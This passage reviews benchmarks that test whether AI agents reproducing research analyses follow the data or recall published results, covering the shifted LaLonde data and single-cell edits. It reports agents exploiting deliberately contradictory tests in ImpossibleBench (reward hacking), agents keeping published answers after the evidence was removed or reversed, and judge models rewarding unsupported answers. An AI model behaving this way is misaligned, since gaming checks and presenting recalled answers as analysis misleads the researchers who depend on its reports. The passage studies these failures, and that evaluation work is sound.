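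Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about corrected passages in European Union law, without giving them the documents. The models gave neither the corrected nor the uncorrected version in 57% of their answers. When they gave one of the two, it was the uncorrected version 45% of the time. Random choice would give about 50%, so the models may not have memorized either version. None of the five was a leading commercial model, and stronger models may have memorized more.

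To find out whether an agent relies on memory, a tester needs a well-known result with a little-known correction, because the model can repeat the original number from memory only if it has learned it. If the tester only wants a match with the corrected value to be convincing, the original result can be obscure too.

Small reporting errors are one source of candidate test cases. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a paper in which 3.848456 was reported as 3.9, apparently because the authors rounded it to 3.85 and then rounded again. The correct value to one decimal place is 3.8. An agent that returns 3.9 from the raw data probably took it from the paper, though it could also have rounded twice.

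An error that researchers have found but not yet made public is an even better test, because a model cannot have read the correction. The tester has to check when the correction first appeared, including as a preprint. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested models on Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles. *Econometrica* published the correction in May 2026, but a preprint had been online since July 2025.

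Toda turned off ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's memory and web search before asking it to check the paper. After some prompting, it produced a counterexample different from the published one, which suggests it had not recalled the correction. But every model Toda tried first judged the result correct, or essentially correct, and none found the error until Toda steered it towards the faulty step. The task was to check a proof, so the models had no data that could contradict the paper.

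### Tests of agents on papers with errors

Nobody appears to have given agents the data from a set of officially corrected papers and counted how often they returned the original numbers. The closest test is REPRO-Bench, which includes papers whose main findings do not follow from their data and code. For each of 112 social science papers, an agent receives the paper, its data and code, and a list of findings. It rates the main findings from 1 (irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible). The right rating is 1 for 20 papers and 4 for 48.

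The best existing agent gave the right rating for 21.4% of the papers. Hu and colleagues raised this to 36.6% with better instructions, but rating every paper 4 would have scored 42.9%. The agents did better on sound papers than on flawed ones. When they rated an irreproducible paper as fully reproducible, they had both inspected the code and compared the results in only 42% of cases. All the agents used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current agents. The benchmark also grades ratings, not numbers, so it does not measure how often an agent returns a wrong published value.

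The misprint in the immigration paper that Alizadeh and colleagues used provided a small accidental test of whether agents copy published results. One coefficient is printed with two stars for statistical significance, but its z-score of 2.458 qualifies for only one under the paper's own rules. The agents' results disagreed with the printed stars in every reproduction, even when the agents had the full paper and could have copied them. This is encouraging, but it is only one table cell, and agents that had the authors' code had little reason to copy.

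Agents can also disagree with a published number that nobody has officially corrected. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce calculations from 111 physics papers. The prompt did not ask for criticism, but the agent raised substantive concerns about 42% of the papers. It raised 85 of its 88 concerns only after running a calculation.

In one case, the agent had read the paper, which reported an energy splitting of 571 millielectronvolts (meV) for a single layer of tungsten disulfide, but still reported its own calculated value of 429 meV. Experiments give 400 to 410 meV, and the agent's method reproduced the paper's value for a related material to within 2%. But Huang's test cannot show how often the agent accepted a wrong value, because there is no list of all the errors in the 111 papers.

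### Claims that failed to replicate

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can recognize that a published claim does not replicate in new data. It uses 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human researchers had already tested on new samples. Of these, 20 replicated and 19 did not. To count as replicated, a claim had to show a statistically significant effect in the new sample, in the same pattern as the original.

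The agent reads the original paper, searches for suitable data, plans an analysis, runs it and decides whether the claim replicated. Nguyen and colleagues supply the new data for the later steps, regardless of what the search finds. In the main experiment, the agent also had the replication code, which it had to translate into Python if necessary.

| Model | Correct decisions, out of 39 | Accuracy |
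|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 76.9% |
| o3 | 26 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19 | 48.7% |

An agent that always accepted the original paper's finding would get 20 right, or 51.3%. GPT-5 did clearly better, while GPT-5-mini did slightly worse. GPT-5 agreed with the human researchers less often when it had to write the analysis code itself. Nguyen and colleagues count an inconclusive answer as wrong, so some errors may come from failed runs rather than from accepting the published finding.

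A reproduction check cannot use these claims as examples of wrong published numbers, because a correct analysis of the original data may still give the published number.

### Coding tests that contradict the instructions

Researchers can create wrong expected answers in large numbers by altering software benchmarks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks in which the tests that check the agent's program have been changed to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might require an answer of 2 where the altered test expects 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions and to stop and report any flawed test. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it exploits the tests.

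In one version, Zhong and colleagues changed a single expected value. GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks from SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which uses short programming problems. In another version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, and GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published results for newer ones.

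The agents could see the tests, so these rates are closer to a measure of copying than of recall. The same model's rate also differs greatly between two kinds of task, so a low rate of copying on simple analyses is weak evidence about complicated ones.

For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues also checked that the benchmark's own correct solution failed each altered test. A tester who uses an erratum similarly needs to check that a correct analysis of the supplied data gives the corrected value and not the published one.

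### Repeated mistakes

An agent can reach an incorrect published value without having seen it. Hu and colleagues cite a study of housing discrimination whose code gave the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". Correcting the error substantially changed the main findings. An agent that runs the study's code will repeat the error, and one that writes its own code might also make it if the category labels are confusing.

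Returning the wrong published value is stronger evidence of borrowing when an agent is unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Suppose an agent that borrows published numbers would return the wrong value 30% of the time. If an agent that never borrows would return it 2% of the time, the borrowing agent is 15 times as likely to do so. If the mistake is easy to make and the second figure is 20%, the borrowing agent is only 1.5 times as likely. Arbitrary errors, such as a mistyped digit or a formula that stops five rows early, are the most useful.

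An agent's answer has to match the corrected value, not just differ from the published one, to show that the agent found the error. Kohler and colleagues traced many mismatches to agents' mistakes and to incomplete descriptions in papers.

### Finding enough suitable papers

Hu and colleagues cite a large reproduction project in economics and political science that found coding errors in 25% of papers. But a tester needs a paper with public data and an error that has an agreed correction and has received little publicity. When Hu and colleagues searched a database of retractions for social science papers from 2019 to 2024 with errors in the data or analysis, only seven met their requirements, which included a public reproduction package, a credible report on the error and a running time under two hours.

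Seven papers are too few to rule out frequent borrowing. If an agent returned the wrong published value on none of them, the tester could be 95% confident only that it does so less than about 35% of the time. Teams that check papers before publication could supply more cases by running the test before they announce an error, though this would delay the correction. Testers can also use tasks with missing data, where any published number is a wrong answer, as in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*.

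Another option is to plant errors. Abram suggests asking a system to replicate a paper and find errors in the original, and warns that a planted error must not be an acceptable variation. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested how well systems read by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but none had to rerun an analysis.

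In a reproduction check, the tester could change 4.2 to 5.6 throughout the tutoring paper and leave the data alone. An agent that answers 5.6 has almost certainly copied it from the paper. But an agent that remembers the original paper would answer 4.2, which is also what a correct analysis gives. Changing the paper can therefore expose copying, but to expose recall the tester has to change the data so that 4.2 is no longer the right answer.

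## The LaLonde job-training data with the true effect moved

The simplest way to change the right answer by a known amount is to add the same number to the outcome of everyone in one group. Researchers at Netflix did this in July 2026 with data from a US job-training experiment of the 1970s. Economists have used these data for decades to test statistical methods and have published the answer so often that a language model has probably memorized it.

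### An experiment that supplies the answer

The National Supported Work Demonstration guaranteed a job for 9 to 18 months to people with poor job prospects, such as former addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. The organizers assigned applicants at random to the programme or a control group, so the difference between the groups' later earnings is a fair estimate of the programme's effect. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, estimated the effect on men's 1978 earnings at $886.

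LaLonde mainly wanted to know what an economist would have concluded without the experiment, and so replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). In 1975, before the programme, the trainees earned about $3,000 on average, the CPS men about $14,000 and the PSID men about $19,000. Simply subtracting the survey men's 1978 earnings from the trainees' therefore makes the programme appear to have lowered earnings by $15,578 (PSID) or $8,870 (CPS). Economists try to correct for such differences by adjusting for characteristics such as age, schooling and past earnings. When LaLonde adjusted for every characteristic available, the estimates were still negative, at −$1,228 (PSID) and −$805 (CPS).

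This exercise became a known-answer test for methods of estimating causal effects because the experiment shows how much the programme changed trainees' earnings. Most studies that use these methods have no experiment to check against, and nobody can observe what the trainees would have earned without the programme, so nobody can tell which method came closest.

Most researchers now use the version from Dehejia and Wahba (1999), *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, which keeps the 185 trainees and 260 controls whose 1974 earnings could be established. In this smaller sample the experimental effect is $1,794, and the naive differences are −$15,205 for PSID and −$8,498 for CPS. Dehejia and Wahba estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that a man with his characteristics is a trainee rather than a survey member. They then compared each trainee with the survey man whose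 score was closest and got estimates of $1,691 with the PSID group and $1,582 with the CPS group, both close to the experimental result.

### A famous number and a noisy one

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, count more than 3,000 citations of LaLonde's study by May 2025 and say it is influential partly because anyone can download the data. The answer also appears outside research on job training. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) prints it as 1794.3 in a software demonstration. Mendez (2026), in *Causal Inference with DoWhy*, puts it on the opening slides of a lecture, together with the group sizes of 185 and 260. A model has therefore had many chances to learn the number and could produce it after seeing only the group sizes.

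The experimental estimate of $1,794 is imprecise. With only 445 men in the experiment, its 95% confidence interval runs from $479 to $3,110. The estimate also depends on which men the sample includes. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) lists experimental benchmarks of $886, $1,794 and $2,748 for three versions of the data. A tester therefore has to allow a wide tolerance, which makes lucky guesses more likely. But an analysis that uses the survey groups would be unlikely to produce exactly $1,794, so an agent that reports that figure to the dollar has probably recalled it.

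### Adding a known amount to the trainees' earnings

Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, describe oci-agent, software that Netflix uses to guide a language model through this kind of analysis. They wanted to evaluate it on the LaLonde exercise but worried that their model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, would recite $1,794. They therefore made altered copies of the data, combining three changes:

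- They resampled the men by drawing rows at random with replacement, so that some men appear twice in a copy and others not at all.
- They replaced the column names.
- They added a fixed amount to the 1978 earnings of every trainee. Across the copies this shift ranged from minus twice the original effect to plus twice the effect, so the true effect ranged from about −$1,794 to $5,382.

An invented example with six men and a shift of $1,000 shows what the last change does.

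| Man | Group | Original earnings | Earnings in the altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trainee | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| B | Trainee | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| C | Trainee | $8,000 | $9,000 |
| D | Comparison | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| E | Comparison | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| F | Comparison | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Difference in averages | | $2,000 | $3,000 |

The trainees' average rises by $1,000 and the comparison group's stays the same, so the difference rises by $1,000. It still rises by $1,000 after adjusting for the men's characteristics. If D is the best match for A, the gap between them grows from $1,000 to $2,000, and the gap in every other pair also grows by $1,000. The same holds for a linear regression, as it did when two points were added to the tutored pupils' scores. In general, the effect on the trainees is their average earnings minus an estimate of what they would have earned without the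 programme. That estimate comes from the comparison men's earnings and the trainees' earlier characteristics, and the shift changes neither.

A tester can therefore alter the answer by any chosen amount without knowing the best way to analyse the data. Nobody has published the answer for a particular shift, so a model cannot have memorized it. (A question whose answer is a category has nothing to shift, and the tester would have to reverse the evidence instead.)

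### The expected slope

Suppose the tester gives the model many copies and plots its answers against the shifts. If the model always recites $1,794, the points form a line with a slope of 0. If it analyses each copy correctly, its answer rises by a dollar for every dollar of shift, so the slope is 1.

A model might also recite in some runs and analyse the data in others. Let p be the probability that it recites, and assume that p is the same whatever the shift. Let d be the shift and b the average error of the model's own analyses. Then:

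average answer = p × 1,794 + (1 − p) × (1,794 + b + d)

Only the last term contains d, and its multiplier is 1 − p, so the slope is 1 − p. A model that recites in a fifth of its runs would have a slope of 0.8. The average error b has no effect on the slope, so the tester can estimate p even if the model is bad at causal analysis. The slope also doesn't depend on which number the model remembers, so it would be the same if the model had memorized LaLonde's $886 instead.

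The formula works only in one direction, though, because other kinds of behaviour can produce the same slopes.

| What the model does | Slope | Answers close to $1,794 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses every copy correctly | 1 | Only when the shift is small |
| Subtracts one group's average from the other's, with no adjustment | 1 | None |
| Recites $1,794 every time | 0 | All |
| Makes up a figure without looking at the data | 0 | Few |
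| Recites $1,794 in one run in five and otherwise analyses correctly | 0.8 | At least a fifth, even when the shift is large |
| Analyses correctly, then moves the result a fifth of the way towards $1,794 | 0.8 | Only when the shift is small |

### The observed slope of 0.8

Chou and colleagues ran this test on a version of the task in which the model had the whole dataset in its prompt but could not run code. The slope was about 0.8 with both the PSID and the CPS groups, and the model's answers were almost never very close to $1,794.

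The slope alone would be consistent with the model reciting $1,794 in a fifth of the runs. If it had, about four of the 20 runs should appear as a row of points at $1,794, including in copies where the true effect was thousands of dollars away. The chance of seeing none would be about 1%. Almost no runs gave that answer, which is good evidence that the model was not reciting it, at least not often enough to explain the slope. This reflects less well on the model's accuracy, since a correct analysis should sometimes land near $1,794 when the shift is small.

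Something else must account for the missing fifth of the slope. Memory could still be involved if the model worked out a rough answer and then moved it towards the memorized figure. A model that cannot run code also has to estimate averages over thousands of rows, and its estimates may be too moderate when the correct answers are extreme. The altered data could also be a cause. A shift of −$3,588 gives any trainee who earned nothing in 1978 a negative income, and a model that drops negative incomes as errors will remove part of the shift.

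The gap between 0.8 and 1 could also be due to chance. Chou and colleagues report no standard error for the slope. With 20 copies spread evenly over the range of shifts and answers that typically scatter by $2,000 around the line, the standard error would be about 0.2.

The assumption that p stays constant also matters. Suppose a tester uses five equally spaced shifts, from minus twice the effect to plus twice the effect, and the model recites only at the two extremes, where its own results look implausible, and in only a quarter of those runs. The slope is again 0.8, although the model recites in only a tenth of all runs. The opposite pattern is harder to detect. A model that recites only when its own result is already near $1,794 will do so mainly in copies with little or no shift. Those copies have almost no effect on the slope, so it would stay close to 1.

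### Agents that choose a method to reach $1,794

The earlier test, which reran a finished script on altered data, missed agents that had chosen their settings to reach a remembered number. Chou and colleagues ran the agent from scratch on every altered copy, which can catch such agents.

An agent could easily choose a method by its result in the LaLonde exercise. When Imbens and Xu applied a range of standard methods to the trainees and the full PSID group, the estimates ran from $4 to $2,420. Suppose an agent tries all of these methods on each copy of the data and reports the estimate nearest to $1,794, the true effect before any shift. With a shift of $1,794, the estimates run from $1,798 to $4,214, so the agent reports $1,798 when the true effect is $3,588. It reports $626 with a shift of −$1,794, −$1,168 with a shift of −$3,588, and $3,592 with a shift of $3,588. Over the five equally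 spaced shifts, including zero, the slope of the reported effect against the true effect is only about 0.6.

Chou and colleagues' result provides little evidence about this risk, because a model that cannot run code has few ways to try one method after another. The versions of their task in which the model wrote its own programs would have been a better test.

### What the disguise contributed

Chou and colleagues conclude that disguising the task "prevents the model from reciting a memorized value". But the copies were both disguised and shifted, so their test does not separate the effects of the two changes. The model might have followed the shifted data just as well under the original column names.

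To find out whether the disguise mattered, a tester would add shifted copies that keep the names and say that the data come from LaLonde. If the slope stayed around 0.8, the disguise would have made no difference. If it dropped towards 0, the disguise would account for the higher slope. The tester should also ask the model directly for the experimental effect, because a model that could not recite $1,794 would pass the test with or without a disguise. Chou and colleagues say that the number may be in the training data, which is very likely, but they do not report checking that Sonnet 4.6 could produce it.

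Chou and colleagues also tried a version in which the model had the analysis plan and a few rows of data. Its answers followed the shift only weakly and did not centre on the true value, so the researchers concluded that it was making figures up. But those runs used disguised data too, so they do not show what the model would have answered if it had known which study the data came from.

The disguise was also fairly weak. Resampling copies whole rows, so it leaves each man's age, schooling and earlier earnings unchanged. If it also kept the group sizes, as it normally does, every copy still had 185 trainees. A model that has memorized much of the dataset might recognize it from these details. Shifting the effect makes recognition less harmful, because the tester can see that a recited answer of $1,794 is wrong, whereas without the shift it would count as correct.

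### Following the data and analysing them correctly

A slope of 1 shows that the answers change with the data in the right proportion, but they can still be wrong. A crude analysis of the PSID data, which subtracts one average from the other, gives −$15,205 without a shift and −$11,617 with a shift of $3,588. The estimate rises by exactly the size of the shift, but it is about $17,000 too low in both cases.

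Chou and colleagues measured accuracy separately, on 20 resampled and disguised copies of the data for each survey group. They compared five versions of the task, from a bare prompt to the full oci-agent workflow, in which the model fills in a prepared notebook that runs tested statistical software. Only the full workflow was reasonably accurate. Its median error was 52% of the true effect with the PSID group and 19% with the CPS group. When the model wrote and ran its own code, its error was not reliably smaller than the true effect, even when the instructions named a suitable method. The version that had passed the recall test, with the data in the prompt, was not reasonably accurate either.

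The CPS error of 19% is about $340 on an effect of $1,794, which is small for data this noisy. Dehejia and Wahba give a standard error of $751 for one of their matching estimates with the CPS group. An unbiased estimate with that standard error would miss by more than 28% half the time, so the CPS result is no worse than a sound analysis might achieve. The PSID error of 52%, or about $930, is harder to attribute to chance.

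Part of the difficulty is that the PSID group contains very few men who resemble the trainees. Dehejia and Wahba found that more than half of the trainees had propensity scores above 0.8, a range with only seven PSID men. Any estimate for those trainees relies heavily on a few men or on assumptions about how earnings vary. In the workflow, the model also acts as a critic that reviews the diagnostics and decides whether the result is fit to use. The critic declined to approve the PSID estimate in 19 of the 20 copies. An experienced economist might well have done the same, but a test that scores only the final number gives no credit for that decision.

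Imbens and Xu doubt that the survey data can supply the right answer at all. They applied the same methods to earnings in 1975, before the trainees had joined the programme, when its true effect must have been zero. All the methods produced large negative estimates. The trainees evidently differed from the survey men in ways that the remaining characteristics did not capture, and such differences may also bias the estimates for 1978. Imbens and Xu describe the combination of Dehejia and Wahba's sample with the CPS group as an outlier in how well it recovers the experimental result of $1,794, so a method can reach that figure on these data partly by luck.

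Careful analysis can even move an agent's estimate further from the target. A common remedy for poor overlap is to drop the men who have no close counterpart in the other group. When Imbens and Xu did this, the experimental benchmark for the remaining men was $1,911 in the CPS version and $306 in the PSID version. An agent that made the same choice in the PSID version and estimated $306 would be right about those men, but a tester comparing that estimate with the $1,794 target would record an error of 83%.

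So a tester who wants to judge the analysis as well as rule out recall needs a better target than $1,794 plus the shift. Imbens and Xu published the code for their estimates, so the tester can specify one of their methods and the rules for dropping men, run the code on each altered copy, and compare the agent's number with the result. The resampling noise and the shortcomings of the survey groups then affect both numbers equally, so the tolerance can be much tighter.

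## Single-cell questions with the evidence removed or reversed

Many published findings are categories, such as which gene marks a certain type of cell, so a tester cannot shift them by a fixed amount as in the altered LaLonde copies. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested agents on such questions with data edited to no longer support the published answer, or to support a different one.

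The questions are about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. Biologists use such data to learn which cell types a tissue contains and how those cells change in disease.

Zhang and Li took their questions from BAISBench, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o generated the benchmark's 193 multiple-choice questions from the findings of 41 published studies, and an expert then reviewed and revised them. Zhang and Li found 22 questions that could be answered by computing a single statistic from the supplied data. They dropped four because the data did not support the benchmark's answer, which left 18 questions from 13 studies.

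### Why one run is not enough

Zhang and Li call an answer evidence-grounded if it stays the same when the evidence stays the same and responds when the evidence disappears or changes. They prove that nobody can establish this from a single run. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an answer is evidence-grounded depends on what the agent would have answered if the data had been different.
2. The record of one run contains only what the agent did with the data it received.
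3. For any such record, there are two possible agents that would both have produced it, one that would change its answer if the data changed and one that would not.
4. A grader who has only the record, the answer and the answer key has identical information about both agents, and so must give them the same score.

To establish the third premise, Zhang and Li construct, for any agent, a second one that behaves identically on the original data but differently on some edited version. In the tutoring trial, both agents would load the data, fit the same regression and report 4.2, so the grader cannot tell which of them produced the answer. If the tester then added two points to every tutored pupil's score, one agent would report 6.2 and the other would still report 4.2.

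The record of a run can still be useful evidence, even though the proof rules out certainty. If an agent writes that it is guessing, it probably is. The same construction works for any fixed number of runs, since two agents could give the same answers on the original data and three edited versions but different answers on a fourth. Tests on edited data can therefore provide strong evidence that an agent's answers depend on the data, but cannot prove it.

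### Three edited versions of each dataset

Zhang and Li made three edited versions of the data for each question and left the question itself unchanged.

- The null version keeps the evidence. It lists the cells and genes in a different order and gives the cells and donors new identifiers, so the right answer stays the same.
- The withdrawal version removes the evidence for the published answer, for example by deleting a gene or a group of patients. The data then no longer settle the question.
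- The flip version reverses the evidence, so that the data support one of the other options.

| Question | Published answer | Withdrawal | Flip | Answer after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which gene marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the hamstring tendon? | PECAM1 | Delete PECAM1 | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 | PAX7 |
| Which cells of the retina express the rod opsin gene, RHO? | Rods | Delete RHO | Exchange the RHO values of rods and cones | Cones |
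| Which major cell type is most abundant in the newborn lung? | Mesenchymal cells | Make the candidate types equally abundant | Remove many of the mesenchymal cells | Endothelial cells |
| Which gene becomes more active in deep tooth decay? | VCAM1 | Remove the deep-decay samples | Swap the values of VCAM1 and COL1A1 | COL1A1 |

Zhang and Li pre-registered the statistic that would decide each question. For the tendon question, they subtracted each gene's average activity in all other cells from its average activity in endothelial cells. The data support whichever of the four genes has the largest difference. They recomputed the statistic on every edited file and accepted a version only if the result was unchanged in the null version, undecided after withdrawal, and in favour of the new option after the flip. The tester therefore knows the right response to each version before any agent runs.

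An edit can leave traces outside the edited values. During development, one agent found a file name in the header of a compressed file and worked out from it that the researchers had made a swap. Single-cell files also often contain summaries computed before the edit, which would still show the original evidence. Zhang and Li therefore passed every file, edited or original, through one program that removes the summaries and writes uniform headers. If they had processed only the edited files, the missing summaries would have shown an agent which ones they were. The agents worked offline, and an audit of 2,944 runs found none in which the agent had looked outside its own folder or at the benchmark's answers.

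### Naming a gene that is missing from the data

PECAM1 is a standard marker of endothelial cells. *Multi-omics analysis of human tendon adhesion* used it together with another gene to find these cells in damaged tendon. The other options in the hamstring question are well-known markers of other cell types, so a biologist could answer it without opening the file.

Zhang and Li ran this question 16 times on each version of the data. They ran Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 three times each in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra three times each in Codex. The remaining run used Biomni, a biomedical agent, with Sonnet 5 as its model. On the original data, all 16 runs produced the answer PECAM1.

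After Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left". The other agents chose it too, although Haiku wrote in all three of its runs that the question could not be answered from the data. When Zhang and Li swapped PECAM1 with PAX7, only five of the 16 runs changed their answer to PAX7, which the altered data supported. The benchmark's scoring rule gives full marks to all 16 answers about the missing gene. After the swap, it gives full marks to the 11 runs that kept PECAM1 and none to the other five.

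This is partly due to the question's wording, which asks which marker "was used" to identify endothelial cells. The original researchers did use PECAM1, regardless of what the edited file contains. An example prompt that Luo and colleagues print for the benchmark also tells agents that some answers "may need some extra knowledge". An agent that still answered PECAM1 could have been right about the question as worded, but its answer would not show that it had analysed the file.

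### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy to measure how often correct answers depend on the data. A correct answer on the original data counts only if the same agent also responds correctly to both edits. After the evidence is withdrawn, the agent must change its answer or state that the data do not support one. After the evidence is flipped, it must choose the option that the data now support.

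They also use the two responses to sort correct answers by how the agent probably reached them.

| Pattern | After withdrawal | After the flip | Runs on the PECAM1 question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Changes the answer or reports the problem | Follows the data | 3 |
| Eliminated | Keeps the answer without reporting a problem | Follows the data | 2 |
| Recalled | Keeps the answer without reporting a problem | Keeps the old answer | 11 |
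| Reacts to withdrawal only | Changes the answer or reports the problem | Keeps the old answer | 0 |

(A few runs fit none of these patterns because the agent chose a third option after the flip or gave no answer.)

An agent can pick the right answer by elimination because withdrawal removes the evidence for that answer but leaves the evidence against the other options. Zhang and Li name the patterns for the behaviour they describe and do not claim to observe the reasoning behind it. Opus described using elimination when PECAM1 was missing, but its runs count as recalled because it also kept PECAM1 after the swap.

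Evidence-grounded accuracy is demanding because an agent has to meet three requirements. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would score about 73%. A low score therefore does not mean that the agent recalled all the remaining answers.

### Results on the 18 questions

The table gives the results as percentages. "Credit after withdrawal" is the benchmark score an agent still receives when the evidence for the published answer has been removed.

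| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Credit after withdrawal | Runs that follow the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100 | not tested | 72 | 67 | 39 |

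On average, the three Claude models in Claude Code answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data. Without it, in a closed-book probe like the one in ReplicationBench, they answered 83% correctly, so the data added only 12 percentage points. Most of the knowledge they used without the data was general, since accuracy fell only to 78% when Zhang and Li also removed the study description from the prompt.

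These 18 questions may be easier to answer from memory than the rest of the benchmark. In *HeurekaBench* (2026), GPT-5 answered 53% of BAISBench questions without data, though part of that may be because newer models know more. It got 35% on *HeurekaBench*'s own single-cell questions, whose writers had checked each finding by running code on the data. This suggests that careful question writing can make guessing harder.

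After the null edits, answers agreed with those on the original data 98% of the time, the same rate as between two runs on the original data. Larger changes after the other edits are therefore unlikely to be random variation.

After the evidence was removed, the Claude agents still received 77% of the available credit. This is a rough estimate of how often an agent would match the published answer without finding the evidence for it. If a broken pipeline has a 0.77 chance of matching and a sound one has a 0.95 chance, the likelihood ratio of a match is about 1.2, so a match would raise the probability that the pipeline is sound from 50% to only 55%. This estimate is somewhat harsh because it counts an agent that uses the data to rule out three options as broken, even though that agent has done part of the analysis correctly.

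In 35% of withdrawal runs, the agents stated that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still chose the published answer. This can be reasonable, since someone who has to choose one of four options and knows that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells should choose PECAM1. The score after withdrawal is therefore better evidence about the questions than about the agents' honesty.

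When the evidence is reversed, one of the multiple-choice options fits the data, so the format explains less of an agent's failure to abandon the published answer. The Claude agents chose the option that fit the data in 61% of runs and kept the published answer in 30%.

The agents' evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Fewer than half of the correct answers followed the derived pattern, about a fifth followed the elimination pattern, and a similar share followed the recall pattern. Haiku had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence was withdrawn but didn't report that anything was missing, and it may have been guessing in those cases. When Zhang and Li required an explicit report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. With only six agents, the difference between the two rankings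 could also be due to chance.

Agents in other fields also ignore evidence they have gathered. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' reasoning in tasks such as identifying molecules and inferring circuits. In 68% of the records, an agent obtained a result and continued without using it, and an agent revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The agents used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the records.

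### Hiding the gene names

The agents might have kept the published answers because they could not analyse the data well enough, or because they gave more weight to prior knowledge than to the data. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless identifier, such as G21386, in ten of the questions and their data. The measurements and the option that each file supported stayed the same.

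| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Runs that follow the flip | 58% | 93% |
| Credit after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy without the data fell almost to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, while accuracy with the data barely changed. This disguise therefore interfered with analysis much less than the statistical format that Bordt and colleagues used, which lowered accuracy even on datasets the models could not have memorized.

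With the names hidden, agents followed the flipped data in 93% of runs, so they could clearly analyse it. Zhang and Li conclude that prior knowledge had been competing with the evidence, though they acknowledge that hiding the names also removes other useful cues. Their explanation fits less well with a comparison of the runs that used real names. Agents followed the flip in 62% of the runs where they had answered correctly without data, and in 57% of the others. If remembered answers were the main obstacle, the first figure should be lower than the second.

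Even with the names hidden, models answered one of the ten questions correctly 80% of the time without data, because they recognized the study from its background description and remembered its finding about an eye disease. Excluding that question lowers the Claude agents' accuracy without data to 22% and hardly changes the other results.

Agents lost less credit when a gene was deleted because its absence was a clue. They checked the three genes still in the file, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one. A tester could avoid this by keeping the gene in the file and giving it the same average activity in every cell type.

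Zhang and Li also tried four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a genetics benchmark with invented data, where the agents had little relevant knowledge. After a flip, the Claude agents' answers changed correctly 53% of the time. Repeated runs on the same data agreed only 47% of the time, so inconsistent analysis could explain the failures. Opus 5.5 solved 42% of the original problems, Sonnet 5 solved 17% and Haiku 4.5 solved none.

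### Graders that reward the old answer

A program that compares answers with a fixed key cannot give an agent credit for following reversed data. To test whether a model that reads the analysis can do better, Zhang and Li gave two such judges the question, the original key and a shortened record of each run, without telling them about the edits. They then calculated how often a run that followed the reversed data scored higher than one that did not, counting ties as half. A judge that ignored the difference would get 50%.

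| Grader | Run that followed the flip scores higher |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 11% |
| Opus 5.5 as judge | 12% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol as judge | 10% |
| Opus 5.5, told to check support from the data | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, told to check support from the data | 73% |

With ordinary instructions, the judges were no better than the answer key at catching unsupported answers. In one case, Zhang and Li had removed the samples of deep tooth decay. Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Biomni each reported that the samples were missing, then chose VCAM1 because of its known function. The Opus judge gave each run 7 out of 10. It gave each run 3 out of 10 after Zhang and Li told it that matching the key was not enough and that answers without support from the agent's own analysis must score low. Even with these instructions, the judges gave some credit to unsupported answers when the evidence had been removed.

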